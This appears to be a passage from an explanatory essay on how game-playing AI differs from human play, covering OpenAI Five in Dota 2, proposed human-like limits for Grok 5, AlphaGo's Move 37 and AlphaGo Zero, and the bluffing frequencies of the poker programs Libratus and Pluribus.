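OpenAI also rewarded the heroes for helping one another, through a setting it called *team spirit*. If hero $i$ earned an individual reward $\rho_i$ and the team's average was $\bar\rho$, the hero received

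$$r_i = (1-\tau)\rho_i + \tau\bar\rho.$$

Suppose one hero earns 10 points and the other four earn nothing. That hero keeps all 10 if $\tau = 0$, but if $\tau = 1$, every hero gets 2, no matter who earned the points. OpenAI raised $\tau$ during training until it reached 1. The commentator Blitz, who played against an early version, said it felt like "five selfless players that know a good general strategy".

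The bots still showed some of this teamwork when not all their teammates were identical bots. At the OG event, OpenAI put people and bots on the same teams without any extra training, and the broadcaster Sheever recalled that a bot had given its life for her. But both sides had bots, so the game could not show how much weaker a mixed team was than a team of only bots.

### New strategies or by-products

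A dead hero returns after a wait, or at once if the player pays gold for a *buyback*. Players usually save this gold for late in the game, when the waits are long and a missing hero can lose them the match. OpenAI Five often bought heroes back early in the game. Berner and colleagues report that it was generally readier than people to spend resources and use abilities that take a long time to recharge, which people save for a better moment.

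Any player could copy an early buyback, since it takes no special speed or aim. The training reward may have encouraged the habit, though. OpenAI rewarded heroes for gaining gold and did not take the reward back when they spent it, so a buyback brought no immediate penalty in training, though it left the hero with fewer items later. OpenAI also had trouble teaching the program to use buybacks. A script controlled them until December 2018, and when OpenAI first gave the network control, the heroes misused them so often that the program's overall skill fell. OpenAI then phased the change in slowly. Early buybacks may have been a good idea, but nobody published a test of whether the program would have won less without them.

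OpenAI Five's way of sharing resources among its heroes looks less like a discovery, because it became more human with further training. Human teams normally give most of their gold and experience to a few strong heroes and little to the *support* heroes. In June 2018 OpenAI Five gave its supports a lot of both early on, which made the whole team dangerous sooner. As it improved, it began to concentrate resources on its strongest heroes, as people do, although nothing in its training penalized strange play.

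The constant pressure may have come partly from OpenAI Five's tendency to gather its heroes and attack early. At an event in August 2018, it destroyed two of an amateur team's three lanes of barracks, the buildings that guard the base, in about 13 minutes, according to GosuGamers' *Bots decimate humans in the OpenAI exhibition match*. It had few other ways to win at that stage. In the list of games that Berner and colleagues give, every win up to the end of August 2018 took less than 32 minutes and every loss more than 35.

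The rules also helped, because until the middle of that month each team had five invulnerable couriers, which made it easier to supply heroes while they attacked. OpenAI then switched to the normal single courier, and the program lost its next two public games, though it also faced much stronger players. By October it could win 48-minute games, and the final version avoided fights when it was behind.

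Good execution makes fighting more attractive, as AlphaStar's Stalkers showed. *OpenAI's Dota 2 AI steamrolls world champion e-sports team with back-to-back victories* (2019) quotes the researcher Mike Cook, who said during the OG match that the humans' position after ten minutes was "really bad" against bots with such execution. The reward may also have made fighting more attractive. In a small experiment, OpenAI trained an agent whose reward depended only on winning or losing. It learned to coordinate fights towards the end of the game but seemed weaker at the beginning. That agent was far below professional level, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a strong program would play with the same reward.

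OpenAI Five's boldness with badly hurt heroes is the clearest candidate for a by-product of its exact information about the game. People usually retreat in that position, but the program seemed to pick out very precisely which attacks were worth the risk. It had exact values for how much health everyone had left, how far away they were and when a shot would land. A person could take the same risks but would misjudge more of them.

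Players copied OpenAI's earlier one-on-one program. Dozens of professionals practised against it after its debut in 2017, and Blitz said that everyone had adapted to its fast pace. So people could use at least part of the style of a program with superhuman reactions. There is much less evidence that players copied the bots in the five-player game. OpenAI's testers said they had learned from playing alongside the bots, but OpenAI does not report what they learned or whether professional teams used it.

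Professionals already used some of OpenAI Five's tactics. For example, it repeatedly gave up its own safest lane to control the enemy's safest lane. This was already the prevailing professional tactic, though it would have surprised many players, and Blitz said he had learned it only after eight years of play.

### Musk's rules for Grok 5

In November 2025, Elon Musk proposed a League of Legends match for Grok 5, a general AI model rather than a dedicated game program. The game closely resembles Dota 2, but the match would put much tighter limits on what the program can see. Musk said Grok 5 would have to use a camera, see no better than a person with 20/20 vision, and play at human speed.

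| | OpenAI Five | Musk's rules for Grok 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sight | About 16,000 values read from the game | A camera with 20/20 vision |
| Reaction | 217 milliseconds on average | No faster than a human |
| Rate of action | At most 450 actions per minute | No faster than a human |
| Coordination | Five copies of one network | No stated limit |
| Strategy | Scripts for purchases and upgrades | No stated limit |

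OpenAI Five might have come close to meeting the limits on speed. It averaged 150 to 170 actions per minute in June 2018, and its reaction time was close to that measured in people in laboratory tests. Having to use the camera would have changed its play much more, because it would have had to judge health and distance by eye. That might have made it more careful with wounded heroes. Early buybacks and group attacks would still have been legal.

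A person with 20/20 vision sees sharply only around the point they are looking at, while a camera can capture the whole screen sharply. Grok 5 could therefore meet Musk's condition and still read the overview map and every health bar at once.

It is also unclear which human's reaction time sets the limit. One Sheep Esports article describes a limit at average human ability, while another, Sheep Esports (2025), repeats Musk's looser "no faster than a human". In International Business Times' *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker*, the standard is a professional player. Limiting the program to an average person's reactions, rather than a professional's, would seriously handicap it against a world champion.

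Musk added the condition that Grok 5 learn the game by reading and experimenting, without training data made for it. This could make its strategy more human, since people would have written most of what it could read about the game. But Musk set no limit on experimenting, and a program that experiments long enough learns in much the same way as OpenAI Five did through self-play.

The lack of a rule on coordination could decide the match. The former professional Joedat "Voyboy" Esfahani, quoted in *LoL World Champs T1 Take Up Elon Musk Offer of Match* (2025), thought it impossible for Grok to win by 2026, partly because of the "legit team coordination" it would need. OpenAI had considered coordination its program's great strength. A single Grok controlling all five characters would not need to coordinate with anyone. Five separate copies, each with its own screen and able to talk only as fast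 as people speak, would face a problem much closer to a human team's, though they would share the same training.

T1, the reigning world champions, accepted the challenge within days. Their star player, Lee "Faker" Sang-hyeok, said in December that he believed T1 could win (Mukherjee, 2025, *Faker Confident That T1 Can Beat Musk's Grok 5 AI*). *Faker, Let's Compete* (Seo, 2025) gave the first quarter of 2026 as the expected release of Grok 5, but in April 2026 the match still had no date.

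By early December 2026 there was no report that anyone had played it. The nearest public step was a three-hour broadcast on 1 December, in which Tesla and SpaceX showed an AI called Groktimus playing the action game Diablo IV alongside people. *L'IA de Tesla et SpaceX a passé trois heures à jouer* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports that Groktimus worked from images of the game and used keyboard and mouse commands.

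## Go: AlphaGo's Move 37 and what became of it

When AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in Seoul in March 2016, a DeepMind employee, Aja Huang, sat at the board and placed its stones. Both players could see the whole board, and each had two hours plus three extra one-minute periods, so the caps, cameras and delays that researchers later built for StarCraft and Dota would have made no difference. A referee could still have limited AlphaGo's calculation, which its developer Demis Hassabis put at 10,000 positions a second, according to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*. Apart from that calculation, anything odd about AlphaGo's play lay in the moves it chose, the most famous of which was the 37th move of the second game.

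### A shoulder hit on the fifth line

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever surrounds more of the board wins. Territory is easiest to surround near the edge, because the edge forms part of the boundary. Players count lines inwards from the edge. A stone on the third line usually secures territory along the edge, while one on the fourth gives up some of that territory for more influence over the centre.

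A *shoulder hit* is a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone, on the side facing the centre. The opponent typically extends along the edge and takes territory, while the attacker builds a wall facing the middle of the board. A shoulder hit on the fourth line gives the opponent only a shallow strip. AlphaGo played its shoulder hit on the fifth line, which offered Lee a deeper strip. Players learned as children that this was too generous and that shoulder hits belonged on the third or fourth line.

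*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour, including two from DeepMind researchers who followed the game. David Silver, who was in Seoul, recalls that Go players suspected Huang of putting the stone in the wrong place. Marc Lanctot was watching in London, where his colleague Lucas Baker was explaining the games to the office. Baker paused, taken aback, and said he would not expect to see such a move in a human game. The room spent the next hour or two trying to work out AlphaGo's plan. One of the match commentators double-checked his screens for a mistake as he said "I think we're seeing an original move", according to Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*. Lee says in a statement on Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page that he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that merely calculated probabilities, and that this move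 changed his mind.

AlphaGo won the game, but it is less clear how much the move contributed. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, calls it decisive because about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo. Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, reported that Yoo Changhyuk, a Korean professional who commentated on the game, blamed Lee's defeat on mistakes he made in his extra periods. Both may be right. The commentators kept changing their minds about who was ahead, and we can't tell from a single game how AlphaGo would have done with a more ordinary move.

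### How AlphaGo overruled its model of human play

AlphaGo included a policy trained to imitate human players, yet it chose Move 37, which that policy gave almost no chance of being played. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how the program worked when it beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. The version that played Lee had larger networks and more training but chose its moves in much the same way.

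The imitation policy, which DeepMind called the *policy network*, learned from about 28 million positions in games between strong players on the online server KGS. It predicted the human's move 57% of the time. A second network, the *value network*, estimated who would win from a position. It learned from games the program played against itself, so its estimates depended on who won those games and not on what people thought of a move.

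Before each move, AlphaGo simulated many continuations. At every step of a simulation it followed the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + u(s,a), \qquad u(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1 + N(s,a)}.$$

$Q$ is the average result of the simulations through the move so far, $P$ is the probability that the policy network gives the move, and $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it. The policy network therefore influenced which moves the search tried first, but its influence faded as results came in. When time ran out, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often.

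Suppose the policy network gives the most popular human move a probability of one half and another move 1 in 10,000. At first the popular move's bonus is 5,000 times as large. After the search has tried it 4,999 times, the two bonuses are equal, and the search chooses between the moves by their estimated results. If all the moves looked equally good, the search would first try the unlikely one after roughly 10,000 simulations, or about a second at the speed Hassabis gave. AlphaGo took more than a minute over each move in the first game, so it had plenty of time to find such a move. It would play the move, though, only if the move kept producing good results until the search had tried it more than any other.

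This is a weaker pull towards human play than in AlphaStar, which DeepMind later penalised throughout training for departing from human choices. DeepMind kept the human model in AlphaGo because it made the program stronger. Silver and colleagues had also refined the human policy network through self-play. The refined network was better at Go, but the search worked less well with it. They think this is because people consider a wider range of promising moves, while the refined network concentrated on the single best one.

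### One in ten thousand

The famous odds come from Google's summary of the match in March 2016, which put the chance of a human playing Move 37 at 1 in 10,000, "based on our data". They do not come from the 2016 paper, which *Nature* published six weeks before the game. Fan Hui later attributed the figure to "AlphaGo's calculations". Neither statement specifies a network or an exact probability, but the policy network is the obvious candidate because DeepMind had trained it to predict human moves.

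The surprisal of Move 37 is then

$$-\log_2 \frac{1}{10{,}000} \approx 13.3 \text{ bits}.$$

The rounding hardly matters. If the true odds were 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 20,000, the surprisal would change by only one bit.

When AlphaGo played Move 37, 36 stones were already on the board and about 325 points were empty. A player choosing among them at random would pick any given point with a probability of about 1 in 325, a surprisal of about 8.3 bits. The human model rated Move 37 about thirty times less likely than that, so strong players were avoiding the point rather than simply overlooking it.

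In the fourth game Lee played Move 78, which Google gave the same odds as Move 37, 1 in 10,000. Nobody could tell from surprisal alone which of the two moves came from the machine. AlphaGo answered Move 78 with a mistake, and Lee won his only game of the match.

People may also play such moves more often than the odds of 1 in 10,000 suggest, because that is the chance of one particular move, and a position can contain hundreds that are at least as unlikely. If the human model was accurate, 325 such moves would have a combined probability of at most about 3%, so a strong player would choose one of them at most about once in 30 turns. The real rate must be lower, because many points are hopeless and far less likely than 1 in 10,000. But a player makes a hundred or so moves in a long game, so a single very rare one is weak evidence of a machine.

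Some of AlphaGo's strange moves were bad. Later in the fourth game, when it was behind, it played several that lost points. Hassabis, quoted by Google Arts & Culture, says that anyone can be original in Go by playing at random, but that a move is creative only if it also works.

### AlphaGo Zero finds human patterns and drops some

The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee was first trained on human games. AlphaGo Zero learned from self-play alone. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, it beat the earlier version 100 games to 0, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.

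"Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge" reports that AlphaGo Zero discovered five common professional *joseki*, the standard corner sequences that players learn, during training. Nobody had shown them to the program. Its preferences changed as it trained. After 10 hours it favoured a weak corner move. After 47 hours it most often played the 3–3 invasion, in which a player enters a corner at the point three lines from both edges. Professionals often play this too, but AlphaGo Zero later switched to a previously unknown variation.

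In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, Silver goes further, saying that in a longer, 40-day run the program produced all the joseki people played, then discarded some in favour of its own. The published evidence covers far fewer sequences but is consistent with his account. The program also learned things in an odd order. Beginners soon meet the *ladder*, a chase that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero understood ladders only much later in training.

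A program that knew only the rules also arrived at these joseki, which suggests that they were more than custom. The abandoned joseki are harder to interpret, because AlphaGo Zero's preferences reflect what its current version favoured against itself, and at 10 hours it favoured a bad move. Its later preferences deserve more trust because the later versions were much stronger, but a program can win 100–0 without being right about every corner. Missing patterns are even harder to interpret. *AlphaGo Zero Patterns*, a page of analysis for Go players by 361points, describes a traditional way of wedging between stones that never appears in AlphaGo's published games. Its author wondered whether the program had found the shape early and dropped it, or had never considered it.

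Silver and colleagues also measured how often AlphaGo Zero's network, without any search, picked the move that the professional played. For comparison, they trained a network of the same design to imitate the moves in games from KGS, which they describe as amateur.

| Network | Accuracy on amateur games | Accuracy on professional games |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation network | 60.4% | 54.3% |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days of training | not reported | 49.0% |
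| AlphaGo Zero, larger network, 40 days | not reported | 51.3% |

Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy qualitatively different from that of human players, because it predicted human moves less accurately than the imitation network but played much better. The gap in accuracy was only three to five percentage points. But move-matching accuracy is a crude measure of how strange a program's play is, because choosing the second most popular human move lowers it as much as playing a Move 37.

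The imitation network lost more accuracy, about six points, when the researchers tested it on professionals instead of amateurs. Some of that drop may have come from professional moves being harder to predict, but changing whose moves the network had to predict made at least as much difference as replacing it with a program that had never seen a human game.

### What players learned

Professionals began to reconsider their play almost immediately. Song Taegon, another Korean commentator, said after the fourth game that people were rethinking moves they had considered bad. His colleague Kim Seongryong felt his own Go had improved within the week. Silver says that players now consider the fifth-line shoulder hit reasonable, and that top professionals study AlphaGo Zero's joseki, which have become the new norm. These accounts are all personal impressions, and Silver helped build the programs.

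*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), a much broader study by Minkyu Shin and colleagues, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The researchers used a superhuman Go program to estimate each move's chance of winning and compared it with that of the move the program would have chosen. Professionals' decisions improved significantly after superhuman programs arrived. Moves that had not appeared in earlier games became more common and became associated with better decisions.

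Lanctot takes the study to show that people improved because of the programs' creative moves. The timing fits, but there is no history of Go without the programs to compare it with, and the same programs also changed how professionals could train. A player who uses a program to find mistakes will make better decisions without adopting any new strategy. Using a program as the judge is also somewhat circular, because a player who copies programs will score well even where the programs are wrong. This is probably a small problem, because the programs are so much stronger than people. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, cite other research on opening moves, where the changes were subtler and looked less alien against the longer history of the game.

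In an experiment with 1,155 people, Brinkmann and colleagues directly tested how a machine's strategy spreads, using a puzzle rather than Go. Players made ten moves through a network of links worth between −50 and +400 points. The best strategy was to accept early losses, which people are reluctant to do, to reach the most valuable links.

The researchers formed 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In half the groups, three members of the first generation were machines that had learned the best strategy by practising on 1,000 networks. Players in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, and copied that player's solutions. They knew some players might be machines, but not which ones.

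In the groups without machines, one person out of 600 discovered the strategy, and four others learned it. In 9 of the 15 groups with machines, the strategy survived to the last generation, although only the second generation could have learned from a machine directly. Players in the last generation of the groups with machines still chose the machines' moves more often than players in the groups without machines did.

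Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a machine's strategy can last among people if it is hard for them to discover, easy to learn, and visibly better. They designed the puzzle to meet all three conditions. A new joseki, or corner pattern, probably comes close to meeting them, because it is short enough to memorise and a player can check it with a program. Move 37 fits them less well, because its benefit came about a hundred moves later and someone who copies the move without knowing how to follow it up may gain nothing. Joseki should therefore spread more easily than the judgement behind Move 37, though the experiment did not test anything so complicated.

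### Strangeness needs a date

If the odds came from the policy network, the 13.3 bits measure how far Move 37 was from the habits of strong KGS players before the match. A model trained on recent games would probably give such a shoulder hit higher odds. If it gave 1 in 100, the surprisal would be 6.6 bits, half the original figure. Conversely, a model trained on recent games could assign low odds to the moves of a professional from the 1990s simply because their joseki have gone out of fashion.

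Surprisal and KL divergence remain useful despite this, because they compare a program with a particular model of human play and don't claim to capture a permanent difference between people and machines. Researchers who use them have to say which games the model learned from and when people played them. A researcher needs games from before March 2016 to measure how surprising AlphaGo was to Lee's generation, and recent games to test whether a program could pass for a person today. To compare programs from different years, the researcher should judge them all against the same games, or changes in human play will look like changes in the programs. The network that imitates human players in KataGo, a later Go program, lets users set the period.

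Even when the games are dated, recent ones are not independent evidence of how people play, because many Go players have learned from programs since 2016. A new program may score as human-like on recent games because people have copied earlier programs. Older games avoid this problem, but no one can collect more of them, and they contain few positions from the new openings. A model of older play must partly extrapolate in those positions, so its surprisal scores there are less reliable.

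If a strategy's surprisal score falls after people see it, they were already capable of playing it but had not thought of it or had not trusted it. AlphaStar's strategy of building extra workers would presumably show this drop, since MaNa copied it within weeks, while its superhuman control of Stalkers would not. A score that stays high is harder to interpret, because the strategy may be bad, too difficult to carry out, or not widely known.

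A designer who wanted to forbid strategies that are too rare would also have to decide which years' games to count. The same rule might forbid a fifth-line shoulder hit if it counted games from 2015 but allow it if it counted recent ones.

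## Poker: the balanced bluffing of Libratus and Pluribus

The poker programs Libratus and Pluribus made some startling bets, but much of what set them apart from professionals was how often they made certain plays, which no single hand could show. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built both programs, working with Facebook's AI laboratory on Pluribus. Both played no-limit Texas hold'em, the most popular kind of poker. Libratus beat four leading professionals at the two-player form in 2017, and Pluribus beat professionals at the six-player form in 2019.

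In hold'em, each player receives two private cards, and five shared cards appear face up over four rounds of betting. A player can fold and give up the hand, call by matching the latest bet, or raise it. "No-limit" means that a raise can include all the player's chips. The pot goes to the last player who has not folded or, if several remain, the one with the best five-card hand. A player with poor cards can therefore win by *bluffing*, or betting as if the cards were good.

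Speed and aim hardly matter in poker, because physical skill can't help a player deal with hidden cards. In an interview with Fortune (2019), Brown contrasted poker with games like StarCraft and Dota, where superhuman tactics can make up for ordinary strategy.

### Why bluffs need the right frequency

Opponents soon learn to fold against a player who bets heavily only with excellent cards and to call one who bluffs with every bad hand. A good player needs a mixed strategy that bets with strong hands and some weak ones. The right proportion of bluffs depends on the size of the bet.

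Take the last round of betting, with $P$ chips in the pot. The bettor holds either a certain winner or a hopeless hand, and the opponent has something in between, which beats only the hopeless hands. The bettor bets $B$ with every winner and with some of the hopeless hands, so that a share $x$ of the bets are bluffs. An opponent who calls wins $P+B$ against a bluff and loses $B$ against a winner. Calling and folding are equally good for the opponent when

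$$x(P+B) - (1-x)B = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{B}{P+2B}.$$

If the bettor bluffs more than this, the opponent should always call, and if less, always fold.

The opponent needs the right frequency too. If the opponent calls with probability $c$, a bluff wins $P$ when it works and loses $B$ when it doesn't. Bluffing and giving up are equally good when

$$(1-c)P - cB = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c = \frac{P}{P+B}.$$

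When both players use these frequencies, neither can gain by changing only their own, so this is an equilibrium (provided the bettor has enough hopeless hands to bluff with).

| | 100 into a pot of 100 | 10,000 into a pot of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bets that are bluffs | 33.3% | 49.5% |
| How often the opponent calls | 50% | 2.0% |
| Average winnings with a certain winner | 150 (1.5 pots) | 396 (1.98 pots) |

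The second bet makes sense even though it risks 10,000 chips to win 200. Nearly half of these bets can be bluffs, and the rare calls win so many chips that a hand that is certain to win earns almost twice the pot on average. Betting 200 into the same pot would earn that hand an average of 300, so the huge bet gains about 96 chips.

That gain depends on the bettor being nearly certain to win. If the opponent calls with a better hand once in a hundred times, the 10,000-chip loss averages about 100 chips per hand and cancels the benefit. A player who makes such bets without choosing the hands carefully will lose a lot of money.

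### How the programs found their frequencies

Both programs learned by *counterfactual regret minimisation*, a form of self-play. After a practice hand, the program goes back over its decisions and works out how much better or worse each option would have done than its average choice. It adds the difference to a running total for that option, called the option's regret. If $R_t(a)$ is the regret of option $a$ after $t$ rounds, the program next chooses $a$ with probability

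$$\sigma_{t+1}(a) = \frac{\max(R_t(a),0)}{\sum_b \max(R_t(b),0)}.$$

In rock, paper, scissors, a program might start by choosing at random against an opponent who plays rock. Paper would have won a point, rock would have tied and scissors would have lost, so the regrets are 1, 0 and −1, and the program switches to paper. If the opponent now plays scissors, paper loses a point. Rock would have done two points better and scissors one point better. The totals become 2 for rock, 1 for paper and 0 for scissors, so the program next plays rock two thirds of the time and paper one third. Its choices keep swinging, but if two such programs play each other long enough, the average of each program's choices approaches one third for each option.

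Two-player no-limit hold'em has about $10^{161}$ decision points, far too many to practise individually. Libratus first solved a simplified game that limited the choice of bet sizes and treated similar hands in the later rounds as identical (Brown and Sandholm, 2017). In the last round, for example, it sorted 2.4 billion possibilities into 1.25 million groups. The solution served as a *blueprint* for the early rounds. From the third round at the latest, Libratus worked out a more detailed strategy for the rest of the hand, and did so again whenever its opponent bet. Overnight it added responses to bet sizes that its opponents had used and the blueprint had missed. By the end of the match, about half of its hands relied on these additions. The design in the original paper contains no neural network, although Dharna and colleagues call Libratus neural-network-based.

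Searching during play is harder in poker than in Go because the right choice depends on options that the players have already passed up. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a coin toss. The first player sees how the coin landed, then either sells it or lets the second player guess. Selling gains the first player 50 cents for heads and loses 50 cents for tails. A correct guess costs the first player a dollar, and a wrong one earns the first player a dollar. The second player should guess heads a quarter of the time, because the first player then expects the same amount from selling the coin as from letting the second player guess. If the sale values for heads and tails are swapped, the second player should guess heads three quarters of the time, even though the guessing rules have not changed.

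Pluribus had to balance its bluffs in six-player games. Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that it computed its blueprint strategy in eight days on a single server, which would have cost about $144 to rent. After the first betting round, it searched ahead during play, but usually not to the end of the hand. It assumed that beyond the point where the search stopped, each player might follow the blueprint or a version of it that folded, called or raised more often, so an unbalanced plan would do badly against at least one of these. Before acting, Pluribus calculated the probability of each action for every hand it could be holding, then used the probabilities for the hand it had. Neither Pluribus nor Libratus learned from human games.

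### The matches

The organisers of the Libratus match mostly made things easier for the humans, whereas researchers handicapped the programs in StarCraft and Dota. The professionals could think as long as they liked and had shortcut keys for unusual bet sizes. If they clicked the wrong button, the organisers cancelled the hand. The professionals could also look for clues in how long Libratus took to act, while Libratus ignored their timing. Every evening they received a record of the cards Libratus had held, including the hands it had folded, and they spent hours studying the day's play with software.

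The match lasted 20 days. To reduce the effect of luck, the organisers put the professionals in pairs. Libratus received the same cards against one member of a pair as the other member received against Libratus. Pluribus played either as one copy against five professionals or as five copies against one. The table gives the margins in thousandths of a *big blind* per hand. The big blind is a compulsory bet at the start of each hand, worth 100 chips in these matches.

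| Match | Hands | Program's margin | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus against four professionals | 120,000 | 147 | not reported |
| Pluribus among five professionals | 10,000 | 48 | 25 |
| Five copies of Pluribus against Darren Elias | 5,000 | 40 | 22 |
| Five copies of Pluribus against Chris Ferguson | 5,000 | 25 | 20 |
| Five copies of Pluribus against Linus Loeliger | 5,000 | 5 | 10 |

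Libratus won decisively. Brown and Sandholm give a p-value of 0.0002, which assumes that the hands were independent. That assumption is only roughly right, because both sides adapted during the match, but the margin was large and Libratus beat all four players individually.

The evidence for Pluribus is weaker. Its margin among the five professionals was statistically significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.028), but the standard 95% interval is about −1 to 97. Pluribus was probably the better player, but how much better is unclear. Facebook AI (2019) added the result for Loeliger, whom many consider the best in the world at this form of poker. He lost so little that he may have been Pluribus's equal.

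Paterson and Sanders (2025), in *Playing the Player*, point out that Pluribus lost chips to the five professionals and won only after a statistical correction for luck called AIVAT. They argue that AIVAT rewards a program for following a stronger version of itself. This misunderstands the method, which estimates the luck in each deal and each random choice and subtracts it. The corrections average out to zero even if the estimates are poor, so a bad estimate adds noise but doesn't favour either side. Brown and Sandholm (2019) say that AIVAT reduces the variance about ninefold, so the uncorrected margin would have a standard error of about 75. A program with a true advantage of 48 would then lose chips in roughly one such match in four.

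### What an equilibrium guarantees

At an equilibrium, an opponent can't gain by changing strategy. In a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, this means that no change by the opponent can hurt a player who sticks to the equilibrium. That player can't lose on average, as long as the two take turns in the better seat. This holds even if the opponent knows the whole strategy, so the professionals' evening study sessions could only have helped them where Libratus fell short of an equilibrium.

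Libratus could only approximate an equilibrium strategy, so a perfect opponent could still beat it. In a small version of poker, Brown and Sandholm could calculate how much such an opponent would win. Recalculating the strategy after each unexpected bet reduced the loss from 1,465 thousandths of a big blind per hand to 119, which is still a lot.

The argument fails with three or more players. An opponent who changes strategy without gaining from it can still hurt a player at equilibrium, because a third player may collect the money. There can also be many equilibria, and players who each follow a different one may not reach an equilibrium together. In the Lemonade Stand game, players choose places on a ring and want to be as far apart as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, but if each player picks a different one, two of them may end up side by side. Brown and Sandholm therefore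 didn't claim that Pluribus played an equilibrium, and judged it by whether it beat people.

Playing an equilibrium strategy doesn't win the most money. In rock, paper, scissors, it only ties on average with someone who always plays rock. Paterson and Sanders built a program that looks for opponents' weaknesses instead, and ran it for 64,267 hands at stakes of one and two cents. It won three big blinds per hundred hands after the site's fees, while the average player lost 13. But a program that departs from equilibrium to exploit someone becomes exploitable itself, which is why Libratus and Pluribus mostly avoided doing this.

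There is also more than one good way to play. *Preference-CFR* (2024) describes a version of regret minimisation that can produce different styles. In three-player poker, it raised a program's probability of calling from zero to 23.9%. Experts had considered this style weak, but the program did no worse against other programs. So a designer might be able to remove some of the strangeness in a strong program's play without making the program much weaker.

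### The bets that looked strange

Libratus's most famous habit was the *overbet*, a bet larger than the pot. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, Brown says people usually bet between a quarter of the pot and the whole pot, and perhaps one and a half times the pot if they feel adventurous. Libratus would sometimes bet around 10,000 into a pot of 100 or 200. A professional with the second-best possible hand might then sit for five minutes, wondering whether the bet was a bluff.

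These figures are recollections from 2023 and probably rough, since Brown also calls the bets all-in and players started each hand with 20,000 chips. Nobody outside the project can count the overbets, because the researchers never published the hands. The team's earlier program, Claudico, also played this way. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (2015) reports that it sometimes bet 20,000 into a pot of 500, and sometimes only a tenth of the pot. Claudico lost its 2015 match, so the unusual bets were not enough to beat professionals.

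Brown and Sandholm write that Pluribus made *donk bets* "far more often" than professionals, most of whom consider them a mistake. A player makes a donk bet by only calling in one round and then betting first in the next, instead of waiting to see what the previous bettor does. Scientific American's *Humans Fold* repeats the claim, but neither source gives a number, although anyone could count the bets in the public hands. They may still have been rare. *PokerBench* (2025), which trained language models on near-equilibrium play, notes that donk bets usually make up a very small part of such play.

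*PokerBench* also shows how donk bets can succeed by surprise. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 made them in 15 of the 60 hands where it had the chance, and won all 15 against a model that had seen few of them in training. Surprise may also have helped Pluribus against professionals, but it can't explain why Pluribus started making these bets, because the program trained against copies of itself that made them too. People may avoid donk bets mainly to keep the game manageable. A player who uses them has to divide strong and weak hands sensibly between betting and waiting in every situation, for what may be a small gain.

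Michael Gagliano, one of the 13 professionals who played against a single copy of Pluribus, says in Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019) that it made several plays that people don't make at all, especially in how much it bet. For Libratus, the documented cause of odd bet sizes is a deliberate design choice rather than something the program learned about poker. Before working out the later part of a hand, Libratus raised or lowered all its bet sizes by a random amount of up to 8%, so it might bet 107 where a person would have bet 100. Sandholm, in *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning*, says that this made it difficult to play against.

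Pluribus learned to follow the same rule as professionals about *limping*, which means entering a hand by calling the big blind instead of raising. It tried limping early in training and gradually gave it up, except from the seat that has already paid half the big blind. Claudico limped with close to 10% of its hands, but this is consistent with the rule, because in two-player poker the player who acts first is always in that seat. Pluribus arrived at the rule without any human games, just as AlphaGo Zero arrived at corner sequences that people already played.

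### Ordinary hands, inhuman frequencies

Elias thought Pluribus's greatest strength was its use of mixed strategies. People try to do the same, he said, but they have to do it perfectly randomly and consistently, and "Most people just can't." This too is testimony, but the programs' design supports it, since both chose their actions from calculated probabilities.

Very little of this would be visible in one hand. In *Rational AI*, Haaf, Singh and colleagues (2021) analysed first-round decisions in the 10,000 hands that Pluribus played against five professionals. Pluribus stayed in with 26% of its hands and the professionals with 27%, so their selectivity alone would have given an observer no reason to suspect a machine.

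A made-up example shows how a difference can hide. In some situation, one in five of the professionals' bets is a bluff, compared with one in three of a program's. Under a model of the professionals, each of the program's bluffs has a surprisal of 2.3 bits and each of its honest bets has 0.3 bits. Neither is remarkable, because professionals make both kinds of bet all the time. But the KL divergence is

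$$\tfrac13\log_2\frac{1/3}{1/5} + \tfrac23\log_2\frac{2/3}{4/5} \approx 0.07 \text{ bits per bet}.$$

A hundred such bets provide about 7 bits of evidence on average, which makes the record about 130 times as likely to come from the program as from a professional. Yet each bet is one a professional would have made, so a test that looks for strange moves one at a time would find nothing.

Such differences also matter for winning. Brown and Sandholm describe a program that limps with 6% of its bad hands and 4% of its good ones. Programmers often delete rare actions as noise, and if they delete everything below 5%, the program limps only with bad hands. Each limp looks the same as before, but the opponent can now infer that the hand is bad. Brown and Sandholm saw this kind of problem with Claudico, so Libratus dropped an action only if it was rare with every hand.

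Opponents need many hands to notice a small error in how often a player bluffs. A player who should bluff with a third of their bets, but bluffs with only 30%, gives the opponent a reason to fold every time. To tell 30% from 33% with reasonable confidence, the opponent has to see the cards behind about 800 bets, and most successful bluffs stay hidden because the opponent folds. A poker site can see every hand, so bluffing frequencies are much more useful to a site looking for bots than to the players at the table.

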